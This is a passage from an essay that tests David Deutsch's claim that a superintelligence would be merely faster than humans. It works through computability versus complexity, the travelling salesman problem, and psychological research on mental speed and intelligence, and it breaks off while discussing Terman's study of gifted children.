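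The fourth premise is Deutsch's answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack anything else, he argues, Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

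### Equal reach and unequal performance

Deutsch claims that humans and AGIs have equal reach, which is a much weaker claim than that they perform equally well. He told Patel that we can have only a limited number of conversations because we will be dead in a hundred years, and that many versions of the travelling salesman problem would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

He also accepts that people differ greatly in what they achieve. He puts nearly all of this down to what he calls software, meaning a person's knowledge, interests and ways of thinking. In his view hardware matters only in cases of brain damage, or when somebody has used up all the speed or memory the brain has. He even guesses that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its neurons to hold the program of a human mind, although its brain has far less memory. (He thinks the project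 would be highly immoral.)

This means his view only partly supports the claim about IQ 333. If he is right about the ape, its intellect differs from ours mainly in its program. He holds that minds differ in knowledge as well as speed and memory, and that any person could in principle acquire the knowledge. Until they did, a machine with better ideas could outperform a person who thought just as fast.

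*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses Deutsch of confusing theoretical universality with actual performance. Computers that are universal in Turing's sense still differ in what they can do, because their speed and memory are finite. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and Pinker, a psychologist, answered that you would be ill-advised to play video games on it. Both are right, because with enough added memory the chip could compute every frame of a modern game, but the player might have to wait hours for each one.

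This is a good objection to anyone who cites Deutsch to show that a very capable machine would do nothing we cannot do. It does not refute Deutsch himself, whose claim was about what is possible "in principle". Suppose a machine takes a week to solve a problem that would take a person 500 years. Both could solve it in principle, but a person with fifty working years will never finish. Ten generations might, if each could continue where the last one stopped. That becomes harder as the work grows, because newcomers have to spend more of their careers learning what their predecessors already knew.

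### Finite memory and borrowed hardware

No brain has unlimited memory, so strictly speaking no brain is a universal computer. Deutsch says the same of his own computer, which behaves exactly like a universal one within its limits. People can extend their memory with notebooks and disks.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether the difficulty of computation will hold AI back, questions how much the notebooks achieve. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation. But the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant, and it is unclear how the ant would know how to use them.

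We do better than the ant because we can often summarise what is in the notebooks. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases settles the question, though nobody keeps all the cases in mind. Deutsch could fairly call this understanding with the help of a computer, because the reasoning that makes the long list sufficient is short. Nobody knows whether every explanation can be shortened like that. If an explanation had thousands of interdependent parts, a person could check any page of it and still not see why the whole was true.

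Patel doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains arbitrarily and easily. Deutsch's argument requires only that this be possible, and no known law of physics forbids it. But engineers can design a machine around fast components from the start, while a brain is made of neurons, which are far slower than transistors. Someone with a fast processor attached would have to keep waiting for the neurons or leave most of the thinking to the processor. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* argues that such a radical change would create a different kind of intelligence rather than preserve the human one. This is partly a dispute about labels, since a child also changes greatly while growing up and remains the same person. Either way, the third premise is about what people could become, whereas the claim about IQ 333 compares a machine with people as they are.

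### Running a program without understanding it

The ability to run any program does not by itself bring the ability to understand anything. A patient clerk could work through a chess computer's program by hand, one instruction at a time, and produce excellent moves without knowing that the symbols had anything to do with chess. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man similarly follows rules to answer questions in a language he can't read.

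Deutsch distinguishes a universal computer from a universal explainer. He thinks an ordinary computer is universal, but he doesn't think it explains anything. He told Pinker that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, since somebody has to create its program, and almost none of that knowledge can be built in, however large the memory. A universal explainer is thus a universal computer that already runs a program for creating new explanations. Even if the first three premises are true, they show only that our hardware is not the obstacle. The program we run may still have limits.

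Deutsch argues that a creative mind can't be restricted to certain ideas. In 1900 nobody could have foreseen that the search for more electricity would lead to the properties of the uranium atom. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, and he expects any other restriction to block some solution sooner or later. In his book he goes further and tentatively assumes that the abilities of a universal explainer all arrived in one jump.

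The uranium example shows that a restricted mind eventually gets stuck, but not that ours is unrestricted, because a mind would probably not notice a gap in what it can conceive.

Patel approached the same question through animals. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a worktop and jump on the handle. He suggested that this is a limited form of creativity, and that if cats can have limited creativity, ours may be limited too. Deutsch replied that inherited instinct is enough to explain such behaviour. A wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest, he said, uses only the knowledge in its genes to solve problems that no robot could solve at the time. Telling a frightening story about a wolf takes much less sophisticated programming, yet no animal can do it.

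This reply keeps a sharp line between people and animals, but it requires Deutsch to classify a good deal of impressive problem-solving as uncreative, and he offers no independent test of which behaviour comes from instinct. In his 2022 essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel had rejected the idea of universal explainers because it could not explain why some animals are clever and some humans are not. The wolf example is at least an answer to the part about animals.

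### Whether anything could lie beyond us

In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch compared human thought with biological evolution, the only other process he knows of that creates knowledge (Naval, 2023, *David Deutsch*). He gave the example of the bombardier beetle, which squirts boiling water at its enemies. Evolution could produce this ability gradually, because even cold water is of some use and warmer water is better. But half a campfire is no use, and none of the billions of species before us evolved the ability to make one, though many would have benefited. A person, by contrast, can imagine a campfire before any part of it works.

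Evolution has not produced a campfire in more than three billion years, so lack of time is not the main reason. On Deutsch's own account, a process can create an enormous range of knowledge and still have a limit that more speed would not remove. He denies that human thought has such a limit, and says that assuming any way of creating knowledge more powerful than human thought amounts to invoking the supernatural.

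It seems wrong to call something supernatural just because some minds cannot understand it, as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. A mind that understood something we could not would still obey the laws of physics, and what it understood would still have an explanation.

Deutsch's better argument is about the burden of proof. He conceded to Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. But anybody can say that an unsolved problem is beyond us, and he thinks the claim is worthless without an explanation. Mathematicians have one for undecidable propositions, because they can prove that no procedure could settle them. Nobody has anything similar for the supposed limits of human understanding.

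This demand is fair, and it rules out vague claims about thoughts we could never think, but it is less effective against claims about ordinary limits. A short life and a small working memory are enough to explain why a particular person will never grasp a particular explanation, and Deutsch accepts both limits. These limits matter most when people compete with machines, because the machine may finish long before anyone finds a way to augment the people.

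### Literacy, IQ and twins

Patel asked whether the least able people could explain everything that the most able can. He cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans were at the lowest level, and said that these people could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He argued that if they could never have come up with the theory of quantum computing, not everybody is a universal explainer.

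Deutsch answered that a problem shared by 24 percent of the population can't be a hardware fault. He compared it to that of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn foreign languages until they had to emigrate, and then learned them quickly. People who can't read a driving licence may likewise belong to a different culture from physicists, and would need to learn many other features of the physicists' culture.

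The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. It tested people in English, and many of those at the lowest level were immigrants who may still have been learning it. Others at that level could add up a deposit slip. But Deutsch's answer is also hasty, because a brain can be less able without being faulty. Height varies widely among healthy people, and the capacity to learn might too.

Patel then asked why people who could learn more would choose worse-paid jobs and lower test scores, exactly as if they were less able. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes what Patel had to prove. If most good jobs required fluent Mandarin, his friend would have to take the others, and people might wrongly conclude that something was wrong with his brain.

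The twin studies are harder for Deutsch to explain. Patel put the correlation between the IQs of identical twins raised in different families at 0.8. Published estimates run from about 0.7 to 0.8, though the samples are small because such twins are rare. Patel added that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Skull size is a real physical difference, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in IQ (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

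Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has thought to measure, such as how well parents treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If parents respond unconsciously to some feature of a child's appearance, identical twins would receive similar treatment even in different homes. Patel objected that nobody has identified any such feature. By Deutsch's own standard this is a serious weakness, since one can propose an unknown cause for any result. Deutsch offered the suggestion only to show that the data don't prove a hardware difference. He is right about that, but Patel's explanation is simpler.

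In the conversation with Walker, Pinker defended the twin research and explained more clearly what it leaves open. Heritability is how much of the variation among a group of people is accounted for by genetic differences. It does not show how any one person came to have an idea. The genes also need not act directly on the brain. A clever child may spend more time in libraries and stay in school longer, so part of the genetic effect passes through the environment.

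On this evidence, Deutsch is probably wrong that knowledge alone explains nearly all the differences between people. His claim about reach could still be true, because a person who learns slowly might still learn anything given enough time. The twin studies don't show whether people inherit speed, memory or something else.

Deutsch's account of IQ would not support the speed view even if it were right. He described IQ to Patel as the ability to function at a high level in the intellectual culture of our civilisation. On that account, a score of 333 would indicate an enormous amount of learned culture rather than speed.

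### What a better method does for the travelling salesman

Deutsch mentioned the travelling salesman problem only to show that speed can matter. It also lets us calculate how much extra speed it would take to match a better method.

Computability theory studies whether any procedure could solve a problem, however long it took, while complexity theory studies how much time and memory a procedure needs as the problem grows. Deutsch's first premise is about computability. *Complexity no Bar to AI* warns that people sometimes infer from this premise that a human must be able to think anything an AI can think, forgetting that humans lack the unlimited time and memory of Turing's machine.

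A round trip through n cities can take (n − 1)! ÷ 2 different routes, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. A computer that tries a billion routes a second needs 37 days to try them all for 19 cities and almost two years for 20, so 19 is the most it can manage in a year. A computer a million times faster can manage five more cities in a year, since 24 would take it about 150 days and 25 nearly ten years.

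In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a better method, which Richard Bellman found independently. Suppose a trip has left home, visited Paris and Rome in some order, and arrived in Vienna. One of the two orders is shorter, and it is the better start to any trip that continues from Vienna, so the computer can store that one and discard the other. It does this for every group of cities and every possible last stop, starting with small groups and using their results for larger ones. The number of steps for n cities grows roughly as n² × 2ⁿ, which is still fast, but much slower than the number of routes grows.

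The last column of this table shows how much faster a computer that tries every route would have to run to keep up with one that uses the Held-Karp method. It understates the speedup needed, because it counts a whole route as a single step.

| Cities | Routes to try | Held-Karp steps | Extra speed needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 102,400 | 1.8 times |
| 15 | 44 billion | 7.4 million | 5,900 times |
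| 20 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 420 million | 145 million times |
| 24 | 1.3 × 10²² | 9.7 billion | 1.3 trillion times |
| 30 | 4.4 × 10³⁰ | 970 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ times |

With the better method, the slow computer solves 24 cities in about ten seconds, while the computer that is a million times faster but tries every route needs 150 days. However, the better method requires the slow computer to store roughly 400 million intermediate results. In a year it would have time to solve 43 cities, but it would need to store about 380 trillion results.

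Deutsch is right that a person could, in principle, also do this with pencil and paper by either method. But at one step a second, 24 cities would take about 300 years by the Held-Karp method and about 400 trillion years by trying every route, so nobody would live to finish either calculation.

Mathematicians have since handled far more cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Nobody has found a method that stays fast for every large set of cities, and many computer scientists believe none exists. But *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that such results concern methods that must work in every case. A particular delivery route may have regularities that make it easy, or the company may accept a route that is nearly the best. The difficulty of the general problem therefore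 puts no clear ceiling on a superintelligence. Scott Aaronson notes, in a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that machines would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat us, not fast solutions to every hard problem.

### Two meanings of "speed"

Calling the machine "merely faster" could mean that it takes less time to reach a solution. In that sense, the slow computer with the Held-Karp method is the faster one, and every advantage that helps a machine solve problems sooner counts as speed, including a better method, a better memory or a deeper idea. The claim is then nearly empty, since hardly anyone would deny that a superintelligence would solve problems sooner than we do. It also no longer supports the conclusion that the machine thinks as humans do.

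If "faster" means a higher running speed, the claim is definite but false for problems like this one. The computer with the better method runs a million times slower but finishes more than a million times sooner. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is not obvious how one would multiply the quality of an intelligence by a factor. No single factor works in this example, because the better method is equivalent to less than a doubling of speed at 10 cities and more than a trillionfold increase at 24.

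The argument sounds convincing only while the two meanings stay mixed. People accept that a superintelligence would be faster because they are thinking of time to solution, and then infer that it would be like us because they are thinking of running speed. Deutsch himself told Naval that a better chess engine is one that examines fewer possibilities per move. He was arguing that such programs are not on the way to AGI, but the remark also describes how a program can improve without running any faster. (Faster hardware has improved chess engines too.)

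Defenders of the speed view have a good reply. A person whose mind ran 10,000 times faster would not keep trying every route. Mathematicians began to study the problem around 1930 and had the Held-Karp method by 1962. A mind at that speed would do those thirty-two years of thinking in a little over a day. Finding a method is a kind of search, so perhaps speed explains quality too.

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure that can, in principle, replace insight with speed. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks their answers. For any problem whose answers are easy to check, it is slower than the best possible program by only a constant factor, so an unintelligent machine could match any method if it were fast enough. But the factor roughly doubles with every bit of that program's length. For a program of 1,000 bits, or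 125 characters, it is around 10³⁰¹, and no physical machine could be fast enough to make up for that. A fast human mind would do far better than Levin's procedure because it already knows which ideas are worth trying, and two minds that run at the same speed can differ in how well they know this.

Readers of Bostrom's book raised much the same question in the online reading group for which *Superintelligence 5* was written. One participant pointed out that a human could slowly carry out the steps of any computation, and asked whether a quality superintelligence therefore differed from a speed superintelligence. Another replied that more speed shortens every task steadily, while better quality can suddenly cut the time for certain tasks. For example, an algorithm that runs 10 percent faster does so on every problem, but one that guarantees a more accurate answer may abruptly make some problems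 easy that used to take very long.

Another participant doubted that the line between speed and quality was so clear. Replacing a search whose steps grow as n² with one whose steps grow as n × log n looks like a gain in speed, since it takes about 50,000 times fewer steps for a million items. But somebody who sees only that the program now finds good designs could just as well see a gain in quality. Repetition can also turn speed into accuracy. A clerk who gets 5 percent of steps wrong can do each step three times and use the majority answer, which reduces the error rate to about 0.7 percent if the errors are independent. This would not help a clerk who has misunderstood the instructions and makes the same mistake every time.

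One participant in the exchange also gave a good example of what speed leaves out. He imagined giving a monkey a universal computer far faster than physics seems to allow. The monkey might know that it wants unlimited bananas, but it wouldn't know how to use the computer to get them. He expected to do better than the monkey, but added that his own ability to choose the right procedure would still limit what he could achieve with the machine.

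## Whether mental speed explains differences in human intelligence

The twin studies don't establish what people inherit. One old answer, the mental speed theory, is that some people score higher on intelligence tests because their brains process information faster. If that is right, a human IQ score largely reflects speed, which is some evidence for the second premise of the claim about IQ 333.

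The English scientist Francis Galton was the first to test whether mental speed explains differences in intelligence. In the late nineteenth century he timed the reactions of visitors to his laboratory, expecting more intelligent people to react faster. He found no link, which Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, attribute to imprecise measurements and inadequate statistical methods. Psychologists later returned to the question with better equipment. Arthur Jensen, who wanted to replace test scores with response times, became the theory's best-known advocate.

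### Why speed might help on an untimed test

Quick thinkers have an advantage on timed tests, and Jensen's theory predicts that they also have one on untimed tests. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has room for only a few items and loses them within seconds. Jensen argued that a faster thinker can do more with those items before forgetting them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an item stays in memory for two seconds and each step of reasoning takes half a second. A person can then take four steps before the item is lost, while someone who needs only 0.4 seconds per step can take five. If a problem requires five steps in a row, only the faster person will solve it in their head, even with no time limit. A modest difference in speed could therefore decide whether a person can solve a problem at all.

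In this example, success depends on how fast a person thinks relative to how fast they forget. A brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would also forget 10,000 times faster, so it would still manage only four steps. Even if Jensen was right about people, a uniformly faster mind would do no better on an untimed test unless it used the extra time to write things down or try again. To benefit from the mechanism he proposed, it would have to think faster without forgetting faster, which would be a change in design.

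### Reaction time and inspection time

Researchers usually measure mental speed by timing people on tasks so easy that almost nobody makes mistakes. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) used a small device with a screen and five buttons. In the simple version, people rested a finger on one button and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared. In the four-choice version, they rested two fingers of each hand on four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. The average 30-year-old took 290 milliseconds in the simple version and 539 in the four-choice version.

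Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which a person can reliably tell which of two lines is longer. A screen shows two vertical lines of different lengths for a fraction of a second, and then a pattern covers them. The viewer can take any amount of time to answer, so hand speed doesn't affect the result.

Both measures correlate negatively with intelligence, since people with higher intelligence scores tend to need less time. *Reaction times and intelligence differences* (Deary, Der and Ford, 2001) measured the link in the general population by giving reaction-time tests and a test of general mental ability to 900 people aged about 56. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The inspection-time figures in the table come from pooled studies of more than 4,100 people.

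| Measure | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time, Deary and colleagues | −0.31 | 10% |
| Four-choice reaction time, Deary and colleagues | −0.49 | 24% |
| Simple reaction time, Sheppard and Vernon | −0.22 | 5% |
| Eight-choice reaction time, Sheppard and Vernon | −0.40 | 16% |
| Inspection time, as measured | −0.30 | 9% |
| Inspection time, after statistical corrections | −0.51 | 26% |

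Reviews often give lower figures than studies of the general population. An article in The Psychologist explains that a correlation comes out too low when the people in a sample are too similar, as university students often are. Reviewers therefore correct some correlations upwards, which is why the table has two figures for inspection time.

Other features of a study can make the link look stronger than it is. When Der and Deary combined people of 30, 50 and 69 into one sample, the correlation for four-choice reaction time was −0.58, but within each age group it was between −0.44 and −0.53. Older people react more slowly and also score lower, so mixing the ages strengthens the correlation. The ability test also allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, which gave quick people an advantage even if they reasoned no better.

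### What a correlation of 0.5 means

As with skull size and IQ, squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, shown in the last column of the table. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

With a correlation of −0.49 between reaction time and IQ, someone whose reaction time is one standard deviation faster than average has an expected IQ of about 107 (100 + 0.49 × 15). The IQs of people with that reaction time would still vary almost as much as those of the general population, with a standard deviation of about 13 points instead of 15.

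The relationship also cannot be extended to a score of 333. Among Der and Deary's 30-year-olds, the standard deviation of four-choice reaction time was 72 milliseconds and the correlation with IQ was −0.44, so reacting 72 milliseconds faster goes with an IQ 6.6 points higher. A person who reacted instantly would have an expected IQ of about 149. To reach 333, they would have to press the button two seconds before the digit appeared. Nobody would seriously extrapolate that far, but getting from human reaction times to a machine with an enormous IQ requires some extrapolation of this kind.

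Der and Deary also found that simple reaction time was more strongly related to ability among people with lower scores, so slow reactions were a better sign of a low score than fast reactions were of a high one.

### The timing of later brain responses

A reaction time includes the time to see something, decide what to do and move a finger. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, separated these stages by recording electrical activity from the scalp. Averaging the recordings from many trials reveals a series of peaks after the stimulus. The peaks at around 100 milliseconds mostly reflect seeing, and those between about 200 and 400 milliseconds reflect later steps such as evaluating the stimulus, updating memory and choosing a response.

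The researchers recruited 134 people aged 18 to 60 from different occupations, and analysed the results of the 122 who attended at least the first two of three sessions. Participants did three kinds of simple task. They pressed a key to show where a cross had appeared, said whether a digit had been in a list they had just seen, and judged whether two letters were the same. They repeated these tasks about eight months later, and in between took an intelligence test with 45 tasks and a set of Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes.

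Reaction speed correlated at 0.43 with *g*, the general factor, much as in earlier research. But the timing of the later brain responses correlated at −0.89 with *g* and so accounted for about 80 percent of its variation. This result supports the mental speed theory more than any other does, and Schubert and colleagues concluded from it that general intelligence is little more than the speed of higher-order processing.

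The same experiment also counts against one version of the theory. If intelligent people had brains that were faster throughout, as Jensen and others suggested, all their responses should have come sooner, just as a computer with a faster chip carries out every stage sooner. Instead, their early responses came slightly later, with a correlation of +0.33. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the later peaks may come sooner because the brain is quicker to suppress activity irrelevant to the task. It would then finish sooner by wasting less effort, without carrying out more steps per second.

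The researchers estimated the −0.89 correlation with a statistical model, because the timing of a single brain response is a noisy measurement. The model estimates what the correlation would be without that noise and the peculiarities of each task. A simpler model gave −0.78, or about 61 percent of the variation. The main model scored 0.83 on one of the two standard measures of fit, below the 0.90 that the researchers had set as acceptable. They relied on the other measure, which it passed.

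The intelligence test included speed tasks, which could make the result circular, so the researchers also calculated the correlation using only the reasoning tests. It was still −0.83. Correcting for age made no difference either. The result is impressive, but other laboratories would need to repeat it with more people before anyone could rely on the figure of 80 percent.

Other researchers have found that a rival explanation, working memory capacity, accounts for more than half of the variation in *g*. If speed also accounts for more than half, the two must overlap. Schubert and colleagues propose that faster processing improves working memory by clearing out irrelevant information, which is close to Jensen's idea. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children as they grew, in which changes in the brain's wiring came before gains in speed, followed by gains in working memory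 and then in reasoning.

Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) argue that attention control, the ability to stay focused on a task and ignore distractions, plays a large part in linking basic perception to complex reasoning. On this view, people with short inspection times may simply be better at concentrating on the screen when the lines flash up. Nettelbeck (2001), in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities*, had already concluded that inspection time does not measure the speed of any single mechanism. But Schubert and Frischkorn point out that some common measures of attention control mostly reflect general processing speed, so results that seem to support attention as the explanation may support speed instead.

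### What drift rate measures

Psychologists also take reaction times apart with mathematical models. In the diffusion model, a person who has to choose between two answers gathers evidence until it is strong enough to favour one of them. One can picture a marker between two lines, one for each answer. Each piece of evidence pushes the marker towards one line or the other, and the person answers when it reaches a line. The model has four parameters:

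- Drift rate is how fast, on average, the marker moves towards the correct answer.
- Boundary separation is the distance between the lines, which is larger for more cautious people.
- Starting point is how much closer the marker is to one line at the beginning.
- Non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

Schubert and Frischkorn report correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence, far higher than for plain reaction times. They interpret drift rate as the speed at which a person takes in information. But drift rate also depends on how good the information is. Some evidence points to the wrong answer, so a person who gets clearer evidence from each glance has a higher drift rate even without taking more glances per second.

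The model's equations show the difference. If the marker starts halfway between the lines, at a distance *a* from each, moves with drift rate *v* and is subject to noise of strength *s*, then:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va ÷ s²))

average decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(va ÷ s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The table starts with a mind for which *a*, *v* and *s* all equal 1, then shows different changes to that mind.

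| Change to the mind | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Everything runs twice as fast | 88% | 0.38 seconds |
| Evidence is twice as strong, with the same noise | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| Everything runs twice as fast, and the lines are further apart | 96% | 0.76 seconds |

Doubling the running speed halves the decision time but doesn't change the number of mistakes, because the misleading evidence also arrives twice as fast. Better evidence improves both speed and accuracy. As the last row shows, a faster mind can also make fewer mistakes by being more cautious, but this uses up the time it saved.

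Researchers can't measure the noise separately, so they set it to a fixed value. Under that convention, a mind that ran twice as fast throughout would appear to have a 41 percent higher drift rate, lines that were 29 percent closer together and half the non-decision time. However, Schubert and Frischkorn report that drift rate is the only parameter consistently linked to ability, and that more intelligent people are no faster at taking in a stimulus or moving a finger. This fits a brain that works with better evidence more closely than one that is uniformly faster, though people can also choose how cautious to be, which makes the comparison less clear.

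Drift rate, the speed at which a person takes in evidence, also seems to be largely distinct from the timing of brain responses. Schubert and Frischkorn describe a direct test of whether faster brain responses make people more intelligent by increasing drift rate. Drift rate explained only a negligible part of the link between the speed of brain responses and intelligence.

### Slower on hard problems

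Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, found that more intelligent people were faster only on easy problems. They used results from 1,176 young adults who had taken simple speed tests and an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles. People with higher *g* did better on the speed tests but took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles, with a correlation of 0.50 between *g* and time taken. If they simply thought faster, one would expect them to solve the puzzles sooner too.

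Higher scorers could take longer on average simply because they reach more of the hard puzzles, since the puzzles get harder and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen.

Part of the difference may come from guessing, which takes little time. The puzzles are multiple choice, so a low scorer who gets a hard one right may have been lucky. Higher scorers may also have been more willing to persist. A person who takes longer does not necessarily think more slowly, since someone who checks twice as many possibilities at one and a half times the speed will finish later. These results contradict the idea that intelligence means solving problems in less time, but they are compatible with higher scorers thinking faster.

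Schirner and colleagues looked for a mechanism by simulating the brains of 650 participants. They modelled each brain as 379 regions, connected according to a scan of that person's nerve fibres. They adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition in each model until activity in its regions rose and fell together as it did in the person's brain. They then used this activity to drive a small decision circuit, in which two groups of simulated neurons represented two possible answers and competed until one suppressed the other.

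When the activity reaching the circuit was poorly synchronised, one group tended to win early and was more often the wrong one. With better synchrony, the competition lasted longer, the circuit used more evidence, and its working memory was more stable. The models of people who had solved more puzzles were slower and made fewer mistakes.

This suggests another way around the limit that Jensen described. In the earlier example, a person who takes half a second per step could manage five steps if each item stayed in memory for two and a half seconds instead of two. Remembering for longer would therefore let a person solve the same problems as thinking faster would.

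The simulation shows that a brain could work like this, but there is much less evidence that intelligence differs between people for this reason. Puzzle scores correlated strongly with the models' performance (0.77 for accuracy and 0.69 for decision time), but these correlations came from group averages and one example pair of brain regions. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Across individuals, the overall synchrony of brain activity correlated only weakly with the time taken on the puzzles (0.13) and hardly at all with *g* (0.02).

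### Time limits and the place of speed among abilities

Psychologists distinguish speed tests, which measure how many easy questions a person can answer in a given time, from level tests, which measure how hard a question a person can answer. Most intelligence tests mix the two. Suppose Ann takes 20 seconds per question but can solve only the 20 easiest, while Ben takes a minute per question but can solve 35. Ann scores 20 to Ben's 10 if the test lasts ten minutes, but Ben scores 35 to Ann's 20 if there is no time limit.

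In *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022) describe a long disagreement about how much speed and level each contribute to differences in intelligence. A time limit can change what a test measures. Schubert and Frischkorn cite evidence that reasoning scores become almost indistinguishable from working memory capacity when people work under extreme time pressure. A correlation between speed and a timed test therefore cannot show how well speed predicts reasoning in general. The 2017 study of brain responses is stronger evidence on this point because its matrices tested level.

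The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which treats processing speed as one of about ten broad abilities, is based on the same kind of evidence. In Wechsler's tests, the speed tests are usually among the weakest indicators of *g*, but they should be the best if *g* were simply speed. Of the two speed tests that Schirner and colleagues used, one correlated 0.43 with *g* and the other 0.25. The two tests correlated 0.42 with each other, and neither was related to how long people took on the puzzles they answered correctly (0.03 and −0.04).

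A supporter of the theory can reasonably answer that these tests are poor measures of the relevant speed, because they depend partly on eyesight, hand movements and how careful a person is. Electrodes record the brain's timing more directly, and the figure of −0.89 supports this reply. But the theory is then about the speed of certain late stages of processing, which is much narrower than the claim that clever people have fast minds.

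### Making people faster

All these results are correlations between speed and intelligence, which can arise in several ways. Speed may make people more intelligent. People who reason well may be better at simple tasks because they concentrate and find an efficient way to do them. Or something else, such as better connections between brain regions, may improve both. A higher correlation does not help to choose between these explanations.

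An experiment can help by making people faster and then checking whether they reason better. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people nicotine through the skin. Their conference abstract on the experiment, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports that 47 participants each took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo. The design was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was being given.

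On nicotine, people reacted faster in a digit-memory task, and one of their later brain responses also came sooner, but their intelligence test scores did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

That conclusion is too strong. If nicotine had no effect on intelligence scores, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time (p = 0.078). Psychologists usually require less than 5 percent before they accept an effect, so the result narrowly missed the threshold. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 5 percent of the variance in intelligence scores, compared with 8 percent for reaction time. It is unclear from the abstract whether intelligence scores rose or fell slightly.

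The experiment may also have been too small to detect a realistic gain. If nicotine speeds people up by a fifth of a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of speed adds 7.5 IQ points, the expected gain is only 1.5 points, which an experiment with 47 people would often miss. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a little extra speed produces a large gain in intelligence.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, participants scored significantly higher on Raven's matrices in a session when they smoked than in one when they did not. The experiment with a placebo is better evidence, because people know whether they have smoked, and regular smokers may do worse when they have to go without.

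Nicotine is also an imperfect way to change speed alone, because it affects attention too. On visual tests that measure accuracy instead of reaction time, it has slowed people's perception. Training is imperfect too. People who practise a speed test may only get better at that test, and Schirner and colleagues note that the gains do not carry over to other tests. Schubert and Frischkorn now think that speed and intelligence probably both depend on the structure of brain networks, which a drug cannot easily change. Their explanation fits the results so far, but the nicotine experiment did not test it.

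Speed is much easier to isolate in a computer, because anyone can run the same program on a processor that is twice as fast and change nothing else. On an untimed test, a program that always carries out the same steps will give the same answers and get the same score at either speed. On a timed test, it may score higher on the faster processor because it gets further before time runs out.

Even a perfect correlation between speed and intelligence in people would not show that a more intelligent machine is just a faster one. Suppose a hundred laptops run the same chess program with a minute for each move. They differ only in hardware, so the faster laptops will tend to win, and speed will explain all the lasting differences in strength. A program that judges positions better could still beat all of them while running on the slowest laptop.

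## Whether genius is fast thinking or a high score

People may imagine an IQ of 333 as a mind far beyond Einstein's. Speed alone could produce such a mind only if Einstein's advantage over other physicists came from speed, or from something that enough speed could replace.

When people call Einstein a genius, they mean that he produced original work of lasting importance. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, call creativity at this level "Big-C", which pushes a field in a new direction. "Pro-c", the recognised work of professionals, and "little-c", everyday inventiveness such as a new recipe, rank below it.

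The definition leaves open whether geniuses have high IQs or think quickly. Psychologists have studied the link between genius and IQ by following high-scoring children into adulthood and by estimating the childhood scores of famous people.

### Terman's children and the two he left out

In 1921 Lewis Terman, who had revised Binet's test for American use, began a study of very bright Californian schoolchildren. Teachers named their cleverest pupils and Terman's assistants tested them. He generally required an IQ of 140 but accepted some children at 135, and ended up with just over 1,500. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) describes the study as the longest-running survey in history.

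The children did well as adults. Twenty-seven percent of the men and 4 percent of the women earned doctorates, at a time when very few Americans had one. Some of this success may be due to Terman, who, according to Stanford Magazine, helped hundreds of gifted children.

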